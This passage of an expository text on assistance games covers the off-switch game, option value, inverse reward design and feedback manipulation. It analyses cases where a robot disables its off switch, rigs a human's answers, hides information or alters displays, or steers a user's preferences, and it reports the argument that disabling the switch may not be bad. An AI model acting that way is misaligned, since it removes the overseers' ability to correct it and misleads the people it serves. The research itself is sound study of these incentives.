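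Now make the odds worse, at 0.6 and 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 12, or −6, so a robot on its own leaves the box alone. Deferring is worth 6 points. With the first set of odds, the prospect of Alice's answer stops the robot from doing something rash. With the second, it lets the robot propose a useful job that it would otherwise have to avoid. In both cases the gain from deferring is the smaller of two quantities, the expected benefit of the good outcomes and the expected harm of the bad ones:

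$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\big\}.$$

The robot is cautious because it expects Alice to answer. If it expected no answer, it would act as if the average reward were certain, by the mean-reward theorem. Its uncertainty about the box is the same in both cases, and it has no special dislike of risk.

Certainty about the sign of U is one of several things that can remove the gain. If the robot is sure that Alice wants the box gone, her veto is worth nothing, even if the robot can't tell whether U is 1 or 100.

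Delay also reduces the gain from deferring. If γ is the discount over the whole wait, deferring is worth 8γ, which is better than acting immediately only when γ exceeds 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the robot should wait up to 137 steps for Alice's answer.

Alice may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever way U falls, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 30 \times e = 8 - 14e.$$

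This exceeds 2 as long as e is below 3/7, so Alice only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. She has to be much more reliable when the robot is already confident. If the box is clutter with probability 0.99, acting is worth 9.6 points and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.2e, so the robot should defer only if her error rate is below about 3%.

The argument is also weaker if the robot can reverse the action. Suppose the lorry comes tomorrow, and fetching the box back from the kerb tonight would cost one point. The robot can put the box out now and retrieve it if Alice objects this evening. That plan is worth 8 − 0.2, or 7.8 points, so the robot has little reason to wait for her to speak.

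### Option value in economics

Economists worked out this argument in the 1970s for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preservation is worth. Because society can develop preserved land later but can't undo development, a calculation that uses only today's expected benefits undervalues preservation if people will learn more in the meantime. Claude Henry described the same "irreversibility effect" that year.

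The missing amount is called quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision, and notes that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older "option value", which economists derived from people's aversion to risk. Arrow and Fisher's version applies to a decision-maker who cares only about the expected total, as the robot does.

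In the box example without delay, the quasi-option value is 8 − 2, or 6 points. Economists also use "option value" for another measure, following Dixit and Pindyck's work on investment, and the two measures differ when there is a delay. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning if one preserves, and the Dixit–Pindyck measure as the net value of preserving when one will learn.

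If the wait discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 7.2 points with Alice's answer and 1.8 without it, so the quasi-option value is 5.4. Acting now is worth 2 points, so the net value of waiting is 5.2. The robot needs the net value to decide, because it includes the value lost by postponing a job that is probably worth doing.

Both calculations treat the choice as all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need to be modified when a landowner can choose how much to develop. A robot that could recycle the papers a few at a time would face this more complicated problem, because recycling each handful might destroy something but also reveal what else is in the box.

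### The off-switch game

An off switch lets a person stop a robot whatever it is doing. A robot can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve most objectives while switched off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if someone switches it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would leave its switch alone. In their game the robot moves first. It can go ahead with an action while bypassing human oversight, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either presses the switch or lets the robot proceed. She knows U and the robot has only a belief about it. Both players receive the same payoff:

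| Robot's move | Human would press the switch | Human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Go ahead regardless | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem assumes a rational human, who presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then never worse than the robot's other moves, and it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U. The proof is the inequality from the box example. They compare the result to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision.

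The result requires that whether the human presses the switch depends on U. Suppose instead that lightning trips the switch at random, so the action proceeds with probability p. Waiting is then worth pE[U], which lies between zero and E[U], so the robot can always do at least as well by going ahead or switching itself off. A robot with a fixed reward function is in much the same position with a human at the switch, because the human's decision gives it no information about U.

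A corollary shows that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. If the robot knows that U is 10 and there is a 1% chance that the human presses the switch by accident, waiting is worth 9.9 points and disabling the switch is worth 10. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore disables the switch.

Real people make mistakes, and a robot should sometimes override them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

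To study less extreme cases, they modelled a human who lets the action proceed with probability

$$\pi_H(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger β means more mistakes. She errs mostly when little is at stake. If β is 10, Alice wrongly keeps a box of clutter 27% of the time, but lets the robot throw out something she needs only 5% of the time. Deferring to her in the original box example is still worth about 5.6 points, well above the 2 points for acting alone.

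If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H'$, the slope of $\pi_H$, measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random. Waiting is better when the robot's uncertainty, weighted by her responsiveness, exceeds that loss.

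When μ is 2 and σ is 16, matching the mean and spread of the box example, the agent gains 5.4 points by waiting for a perfectly rational human. If σ falls to 1, the agent gains less than a hundredth of a point, so even rare human mistakes can cancel the gain.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They represent a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for her. In the box example, if she wrongly blocks a good action with probability $e_+$ and wrongly allows a bad one with probability $e_-$, deferring is worth

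$$8(1 - e_+) - 6e_-.$$

Wrongly approving a request and wrongly refusing one have different effects. If Alice approves every request without reading it, she never blocks a useful action ($e_+ = 0$) but lets every harmful one through ($e_- = 1$). Deferring to her is then worth 2 points, the same as not asking, so a robot that correctly models her inattention has no reason to wait for her approval. If she refuses every request, deferring is worth 0 points.

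In these versions of the game, the robot starts with a given belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn its belief from the human's earlier choices. In their running example, the human compares risottos made with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates how much she would like each amount. It can then make a new recipe, keep to her usual one or let her decide. She may choose at random between dishes she can hardly tell apart. They again found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

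### What the game leaves out

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

Rohin Shah raised a related objection in his *Alignment Newsletter*. The game ends as soon as the human decides, whereas a real robot that stays on can keep working and learning. Suppose Alice's robot can do another 20 points' worth of work if it stays on, and she would want that work done whatever is in the box. If the robot leaves the switch alone and she presses it when the box is valuable, the robot expects 0.8 × 30, or 24 points. If it disables the switch, does nothing until it understands her objection, and then acts on what it has learned, it expects 8 + 20, or 28 points. Shah doesn't find this outcome obviously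 bad, because the robot sits idle until it can be useful. He expects really bad outcomes only if the robot becomes confident in the wrong reward.

A person who presses an off switch usually wants the machine to stop, and a robot that disables the switch for her own good has removed her last defence against its mistakes. The theorem supports deference when pressing the switch only blocks a bad action, but doesn't guarantee it when shutdown also destroys opportunities that the robot values on her behalf.

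The robot may also know things that the human doesn't. Suppose it sees water pouring into the cellar and wants to shut off the mains while Alice is in the shower. She would say no because she doesn't know about the leak, so her veto would not be a reliable guide to U. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that she can judge the action correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that, in optimal play, even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. A limited ability to exchange messages can even make the robot defer less, because it allows new joint strategies in which the robot defers only in selected cases.

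### Which jobs the robot does alone

A robot that deferred on everything would be safe from most of these mistakes and of little use. The robot in an assistance game defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. If each interruption costs Alice one point, a morning's jobs might look like this:

| Job | Value if she wants it | Value if she doesn't | Chance she doesn't | Gain from her veto | Robot's choice |
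|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the hall | +2 | — | 0% | 0 | Does it |
| Throw out wilting flowers | +2 | −3 | 10% | 0.3 | Does it |
| Turn off the hob under an empty pan | +50 | −2 | 1% | 0.02 | Does it |
| Put out the box of papers | +10 | −30 | 20% | **6** | Asks |

The robot throws out the flowers without asking because little is at stake. The hob matters much more, but the robot deals with it without asking too, because it is confident in its belief and a mistake would do little harm. It interrupts the person only about the box, where there is a real chance of error and a mistake would cause a large loss.

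The robot can also prepare for Alice's answer by moving the box from the middle of the hall to a dry place by the door, which clears the way for the vacuuming. Like making the plain pie crust, this is useful under every likely θ, whether Alice wants to keep the papers or recycle them, and it leaves that choice open. The veto makes the robot careful with the box but doesn't stop it from finishing the other three jobs in the meantime.

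A designer can make the robot more deferential by making it less certain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of their game where the robot first receives a noisy signal of the human's preference. The expected value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule justified. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value, and the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from.

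Alice's veto can stop a bad proposal, but the robot still has to find a good one. If it ignores its evidence about which of twenty jobs she wants, it will probably propose the wrong one, and she can only refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

### Worst-case planning

A robot can be cautious for other reasons, which can make it behave very differently when an answer is coming. A worst-case planner chooses the action with the best result under the least favourable reward function it considers plausible. Putting the box out could score −30 and leaving it scores 0, so the planner leaves it. This protects Alice's papers even if she is away for a year and nobody can ask her.

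When she is at home, the same rule can stop the robot from asking her. If asking lowers the score by one point, the worst result of asking is −1, when she says no. Leaving the box without asking guarantees 0. The worst-case planner therefore leaves the box, giving up an expected 7 points to avoid a possible loss of one.

Low-percentile planning is less strict, but its behaviour can change abruptly. A robot that maximises the tenth percentile of its score also leaves the box. One that maximises the twenty-fifth percentile ignores the 20% chance of disaster and scores acting at 10 and asking at 9, so it throws the box away without asking. Both planners choose correctly by their own standards, but those standards undervalue the human's answer.

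### Inverse reward design

Inverse reward design, the last section's method for interpreting a designer's written reward, gives the robot an appropriate belief about the true reward. The robot's caution comes from how it plans with that belief, though it is often attributed to inverse reward design itself.

In their 2017 paper on the method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward function on a map of dirt and grass, and it works well. The robot then faces a map that is 5% lava. Because she never tested her reward function on lava, the robot stays unsure about lava but trusts what she wrote about grass.

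A robot that maximises expected reward will still cross lava whenever that shortens the route if it believes lava is as likely to be good as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used worst-case planning. Their robot sampled plausible reward functions and looked for a path that did well under the worst of them. It avoided lava much more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally.

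They also tried a harder version in which the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot still tended to avoid lava when the designer's reward was a direct function of those numbers. All the methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

The worst-case rule was more robust when the agent chose the worst reward function separately at each step than when it chose one for the whole path. This is because the sample then needs only one function that penalises lava, rather than a single function that gives suitably pessimistic rewards for every kind of terrain.

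The planner also needs a reference point. Adding the same features to every option never changes which has the highest expected reward, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the designer sets one option's features to zero, a worst-case planner will choose that option unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward function. In the box example, leaving the box is the zero option, so the planner treats it as safe, which would be a poor default if the box were blocking a fire exit.

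*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions. This rules out unexpected benefits as well as dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. They expected that it would be better to use the robot's belief about the reward to ask the designer follow-up questions, and Mindermann and colleagues later built a system that does this.

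A robot that expects an answer to its questions can combine the belief from inverse reward design with the planning of an assistance game. It stops at the edge of the unfamiliar terrain, asks what it is, and crosses if the answer is gold. If no answer is coming, the belief alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, so the designer has to add risk aversion or give it a starting belief that unfamiliar terrain is probably bad.

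### Side-effect penalties and a rule to ask first

A penalty on side effects makes the robot reluctant to change things that its reward function doesn't mention. Hadfield-Menell analyses an ideal case in which the robot leaves all such things as they are. In that case, if the reward function is right about the things it does mention, any increase in reward is a real improvement for the human. But the robot has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things, and the best outcome may require changing some of them.

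He shows that feedback can remove this second limitation. Suppose the robot has a fixed number of hours to divide among cleaning, cooking, gardening and repairs. At regular intervals, Alice names the job where another hour would help her most and the one where it would help least. The robot moves time from the second to the first and leaves the others alone. If each job has diminishing returns, repeating this leads to the best division of hours. Under suitable conditions, either a fixed penalty or regular corrections can guarantee some improvement, but neither alone guarantees the best result.

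A penalty that takes no account of feedback can make the robot ignore permission. If the robot loses 15 points for any permanent change, putting out the box scores −5 even after Alice has told it to go ahead, so it leaves the box whether or not she can be reached. The designer can exempt changes that Alice has approved, but the robot still needs some reason to seek her approval.

A robot with a fixed rule to ask before every action saves the papers, and takes the box out when Alice wants it gone. But it also asks about the vacuuming and the flowers, and about the hob while the pan burns. If it can't reach Alice, it waits. An assistance-game robot would ask only about the box and would turn off the hob at once.

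The policies compare as follows on the box alone, with a cost of one point per question and the permanent-change penalty left out of the scores, since Alice doesn't pay it:

| Source of caution | Alice can answer | Alice cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Planning over her feedback | Asks: 7 points | Puts the box out: 2 points |
| Worst-case planning, with or without inverse reward design | Leaves it: 0 | Leaves it: 0 |
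| Fixed penalty on permanent changes | Leaves it: 0 | Leaves it: 0 |
| Rule to ask first | Asks: 7 points | Waits: 0 |

Planning over feedback has the highest expected score in both columns, but when Alice can't answer, it also has a one in five chance of destroying something she needs. If that loss is worse than the −30 used in the example, the designer should change the number. Below −40, the robot leaves the box alone without any separate rule about risk. If the designer doesn't trust the numbers at all, she can add worst-case planning or a penalty for the times when nobody can answer, but the robot will then leave some useful jobs undone.

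## Teaching the agent and steering the human

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her can choose her actions partly to teach it, which usually helps them both. A robot that plans over her feedback can likewise choose its actions for their effect on what she says and does. This influence may help or harm her, depending on exactly what the robot maximises.

### Why an expert can be a poor teacher

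Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the person behaves as an expert would if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some games, when the robot responds as well as it can to such expert demonstrations, the person does better by behaving differently (Theorem 3).

The proof uses the office-supplies game, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1−θ. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. If the robot sees her make two staples, it believes that θ is between 0 and 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

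Now suppose that θ is slightly below 1/2. If the human makes two staples, the pair end up with 92 staples, worth 92(1−θ). If she makes one of each, they end up with 51 paperclips and 51 staples, worth 51 points whatever θ is. The two choices are equally good when

$$92(1-\theta) = 51, \quad\text{so}\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446.$$

The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each. If θ is 0.49, for example, making one of each loses her 0.02 points on her own two items but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 points to 50.

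The robot has no reason to change its policy in response. Two staples now mean that θ is below 0.446, and 90 staples are still the best reply. The average total over all values of θ rises from 69 points to about 69.3. The gain is small because her choice differs from the expert's in only 11% of cases. If she overdoes the teaching by using cut-offs at 1/3 and 2/3, as in the earlier version of this example, the average total falls to about 68.1. A person with a θ of 0.35 would then make one of each and get 51 points, instead of the 59.8 she would have got by making two staples.

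Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, where the robot has more to learn from a demonstration. The human first steers the robot around a grid while the robot observes. The robot then steers itself from a random starting square. The reward in each square is a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. Each feature is strongest around a known point on the map. An expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is but little about the rest of the map.

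To produce a more instructive demonstration, the researchers chose the path τ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here φ(τ) is the total amount of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the human collects. The second term penalises her for any difference between φ(τ) and $\phi_\theta$, the average feature totals the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to teach. On a map with two good areas, the resulting path visits both, and the robot infers a much more accurate map of the reward.

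They compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through its errors, the difference between the behaviour implied by the inferred θ and the true θ, and the distance between the two reward functions. The advantage on the last two measures was larger with 3 features, which the researchers took as a sign that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

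The robot's expectations of the human also mattered. It lost the least reward when it expected a person who usually acts well but sometimes slips. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the demonstration. If it expected perfect behaviour, many values of θ predicted the same path, so the human had no way to show which one was correct.

The human in this experiment was a program that knew θ and the robot's learning algorithm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict that experienced users will also come to choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, but the experiment did not test whether real people do this, or do it well.

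### Learning while the work goes on

With assistance, people don't have to stop work to teach the robot. Shah and colleagues count this as a third benefit, alongside planning for future answers and asking only relevant questions. The robot can learn from what people do as they go about their day and use what it learns during the same task, which a two-stage reward learner cannot do.

Suppose Alice takes flour out of the cupboard, and is equally likely to be making a cake or a pie. Having the right tin ready is worth 3 points, and asking her which she is making loses 1. The robot would average 1.5 points by guessing and get 2 by asking. Suppose also that people making a cake take out eggs next 90% of the time, and people making a pie do so 20% of the time. A robot that waits to see whether she takes out eggs will choose the right tin 85% of the time, averaging 2.55 points without interrupting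 her. In the meantime, it can heat the oven, which she needs for either.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, studied whether behaviour like this would appear without anyone programming it. They trained two neural networks together, a "principal" that stood in for the human and an "assistant". The networks moved around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds, and had ten steps to collect as many of the right kind as they could. Both gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one. Only the principal's input showed which kind was right. The networks couldn't exchange messages, and the assistant saw no rewards until the task was over, so it could learn what to collect only by watching the principal.

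The pair scored 4.6 on average, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to work alone and 4.9 when the researchers told the assistant which kind to collect. When each move by the principal lost the pair 0.4 points, the advantage over working alone was much larger, with the pair scoring 3.6 and the lone principal 1.2. The principal in the pair then moved very little, and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. The assistant had learned to infer which kind to collect from the principal's stillness as well as its movements, since if the principal doesn't go for a nearby circle, the circles are probably the wrong kind.

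In other set-ups, the assistant's behaviour was closer to asking questions. When each network could see only one square in each direction, the assistant followed the principal until it made a revealing move, then collected objects by itself. Another test had a single object, and in half the games the assistant already had information about whether to collect it. The principal could not tell which games these were, so it had little reason to provide the information unprompted. When the assistant lacked the information, it moved into the principal's view. The principal then went to look at the object, and took one more step towards it only if the assistant should collect it.

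In the last experiment, ten people unfamiliar with the research took the principal's place, each playing 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone. They averaged 4.2 with the assistant and 3.8 alone, a statistically significant improvement, but still below the 4.6 that assistants achieved with the networks they had trained alongside. Woodward and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the 12% of games in which the assistant consistently collected the wrong kind. Without those games, people and networks did equally well as partners.

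The assistants had learned the habits of one partner. In one experiment, the two networks tended to make their first move in the same direction, but that direction differed between training runs. A person who works with such an assistant does not know the conventions it has learned. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a whole population of partners, so that it can't rely on the quirks of one.

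### Settling on a code in one round

The human and the robot could also arrive at a shared code by reasoning separately. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how this might work in their block-building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks beside the stack, while Shape B needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. The players earn a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

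Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 1/4 and interprets the human's moves as those of an expert working alone. We saw earlier that if she puts her block beside the stack, the probability the robot gives A rises only to 0.4. Its best move is to put its own block on top, which completes shape B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot is certain that she wants B and puts its block beside the stack, which also completes B. So if she wants shape A, she can't get it.

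This happens whenever the robot's starting belief b in shape A is below 1/3. The most that one move can raise it to is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b},$$

which is then less than 1/2. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. Assuming that the human is more rational doesn't raise it, because putting the block beside the stack is a perfectly good move for someone who wants B.

Their solution adds one round of reasoning. The human considers how this literal-minded robot would respond to each of her moves, and chooses the move with the best result. The actual robot then interprets her move as coming from someone who reasons in this way. It matters that she expects the literal robot to slip occasionally and choose the worse move. If its chance of choosing a move is proportional to the exponential of the move's expected score, her expected scores are:

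| Her move | If she wants shape A | If she wants shape B |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the stack | **0.80** | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | **1.76** |

Someone who wants A should put her block beside the stack, and someone who wants B should put it on top. The actual robot can work out the same table, so it takes a block beside the stack as proof that she wants A. They then complete the right shape every time and score the full two points. If she had expected a literal robot that never slips, each move would have scored 0 for shape A and 2 for shape B, so she would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

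Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies under two conditions. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and signalling must still let the pair achieve the best score possible for that goal. The office-supplies game meets neither condition, because the human has three actions for infinitely many values of θ, and making one of each when θ is 0.49 loses her 0.02 points.

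The gain also depends on the human using the code. If people who want shape B choose at random between their two good moves, the robot sometimes builds A for them by mistake. With the same starting belief of 1/4, it then averages 1.25 points, compared with 1.5 for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that their robot at least gives the human control, since she can always get either shape once she knows how it responds. They tested the method on the block game with a mathematical model of the human, so we don't yet know how readily people learn such a code.

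### When changing the answer pays

The robot can also influence what Alice says. Suppose that in the pie example it could get rid of the cherries and blueberries, whose value we can ignore, before Alice comes home. She would then be certain to say "apple" when it asks.

If θ is the pie Alice really wants, this gains the robot nothing. It knows that she would now say "apple" whatever she wanted, so her answer is no longer evidence, and the robot's belief that she wants apple stays at 0.4. Even with the apple-only crust, its expected score is 0.4 × 12 − 1, or 3.8 points. If it leaves the fruit alone, makes the plain crust and asks an honest question, it expects 9 points. In an assistance game with a fixed θ and a correct human model, tampering with an answer makes the answer less useful without changing which pie is good.

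Suppose the designer defines the right pie as whichever one Alice names. The robot makes the apple-only crust, gets rid of the other fruit, asks its question and scores 12 − 1 = 11 points, against 9 for the honest plan. The robot could take the same action and predict her answer equally well before, but rigging the answer is now its best plan. An interleaved reward learner would not set out to do this, because it ignores future answers when it chooses its actions. An agent that plans over future feedback therefore has an incentive to manipulate that feedback if the designer treats it as the definition of the goal instead of as evidence about the goal.

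Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out conditions under which a learning process is safe from this. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history h of actions and observations. The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the environment μ settle those probabilities and the history only provides evidence about μ:

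$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

A weaker condition is that the process be *unriggable*, which means that at any point, the expected final reward function is the same for every policy the agent might follow from there.

Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the matter by asking one parent. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because banking is the easier career to do well in. Whether the process is safe depends on what the parents would say:

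| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, on either career with equal probability | Even odds | Even odds, and always the same answer as the mother | Uninfluenceable |
| Each gives either answer with equal probability, independently | Even odds | Even odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

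In the last case, the child in effect chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of one point for asking the mother. The child still asks her, even though this lowers the reward under either career, because a banker's 10 points minus the penalty is more than the 1 point available to a doctor. They prove that every riggable process either leads to this kind of certain loss or would do so if its reward functions were relabelled.

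When the parents answer independently, the child can't favour either career on average. But if they disagree, the result still depends on which of them the child asks, so no fact about the world determines the right career. A chess example shows why this can matter. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

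Armstrong and colleagues propose to repair such processes with a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes down in the next hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise the one that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on gains nothing by writing its own, since that would not change what the person would have written. They tested the idea in a small grid world with the same careers and a charge of 0.1 points per step. They took the mother's answer to be the correct one, and their counterfactual agent sought to maximise the reward she would name if asked:

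| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent: score by its own measure | Ordinary agent: true score | Counterfactual agent: true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks over to ask the mother a question whose answer it already knows, because the rule doesn't count the answer until she gives it. In the second row, it asks neither parent. Both would say "doctor", but until one does, the rule gives each career a probability of one half, so the agent pursues the banker's money. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer.

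An assistance game with a fixed θ satisfies the stronger condition. Nature draws θ at the start, and a Bayesian robot that knows what Alice would say has already taken her answer into account, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the designer has to specify in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, down to what it means to ask a parent. In an assistance game, the human model is this specification.

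### Interfering with what the human sees

An assistant with the right goal and no incentive to rig the human's answers may still have a reason to withhold information from the human. Emmons and colleagues studied this in assistance games where neither player sees the whole state of the world. They define an action as interfering with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human strictly more information.

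In some cases the shared goal favours openness. Suppose an assistant tries to install some software, succeeds half the time, and can choose whether to keep a log that the human will see. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains a point if the installation worked and loses two if it failed. Without the log, running it would score −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and scores 0. With the log, she runs it only when it will work, for an average of 0.5. An optimal assistant therefore keeps the log, even when it records the assistant's own failure. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, where a system trained to win approval can have an incentive to hide its errors. They prove more generally that if the human plays optimally and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to interfere.

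They found three situations in which an assistant has a reason to interfere. In one, the assistant knows something and has no other way to communicate it. Suppose the human wants to install one of ten versions of a program and asks for a list of the available ones. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions, so that she can pick any that remain.

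Each removal, taken by itself, deprives her of information. But if she knows the assistant's policy, the short list is more useful than the full one because it also shows her what is compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference in this broader sense, where the human interprets what she sees in light of the assistant's whole policy. If the assistant can send her a message, it doesn't need to remove anything.

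An assistant may also interfere in order to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job, both built for ordinary processing. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for ordinary or graphics processing, and only slightly about the brand of chip. The assistant, which will have to choose machines for her later, can alter the display so that one of the two appears to be a graphics machine. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers. This counts as interference even when one considers the assistant's whole policy. The incentive disappears if she and the assistant can send each other messages, or if she is willing to signal her preference by making a choice that would otherwise be slightly worse for her.

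The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. In another example, the human has to choose between two settings for a command. A short summary identifies the better setting but not how much better it is. The full manual provides both. The better setting is worth either 1 or 7 points with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. With the summary, she treats the better one as worth 4. If her chance of choosing it follows the usual model of noisy choice, with a rationality of 1, her expected scores are

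$$\text{summary: } \frac{4}{1+e^{-4}} \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \frac12\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}} + \frac{7}{1+e^{-7}}\right) \approx 3.86.$$

When the manual shows her that only one point is at stake, she becomes careless, and this outweighs the extra care she takes when it shows that seven are. In this example, the summary is better than the manual only if her rationality is above about 0.77, so the case for withholding the manual is, perhaps surprisingly, weakest for the least rational people. The difference between the summary and the manual is small, and it depends on a model in which people make more mistakes when the stakes are lower.

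Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation to measure the trade-off. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide any product from her. When the assistant saw no attributes, each product it hid lowered her average score. The best number of products to hide rose with the number of attributes it saw. When it saw two, the best number also depended on how well she chose.

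If the person chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four of the five products, which makes the choice for her. This raises her average score from 1 point to about 1.21. But a perfectly rational person who sees all five averages about 1.33, so hiding four would lower her score.

In all these cases the interference benefits the human, because the assistant shares her goal and acts optimally. She can also keep an accurate picture of the world if she knows the assistant's policy, so Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. A real user probably doesn't know the policy, so she can't tell whether a short list or an altered display came from such an assistant or from one with worse aims or judgement. A designer can remove two of the three incentives by giving the user and the assistant good ways to communicate, but this doesn't remove the incentive to withhold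 information to save her from her own mistakes.

### When preferences change

The argument that a robot gains nothing by tampering with answers assumes that θ stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, θ can change at every step, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes.

Their main example is a system that can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. He initially rates seeing one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, it recovers its initial loss at the second step and is ahead by the third. With any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to convert him and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by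 reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective.

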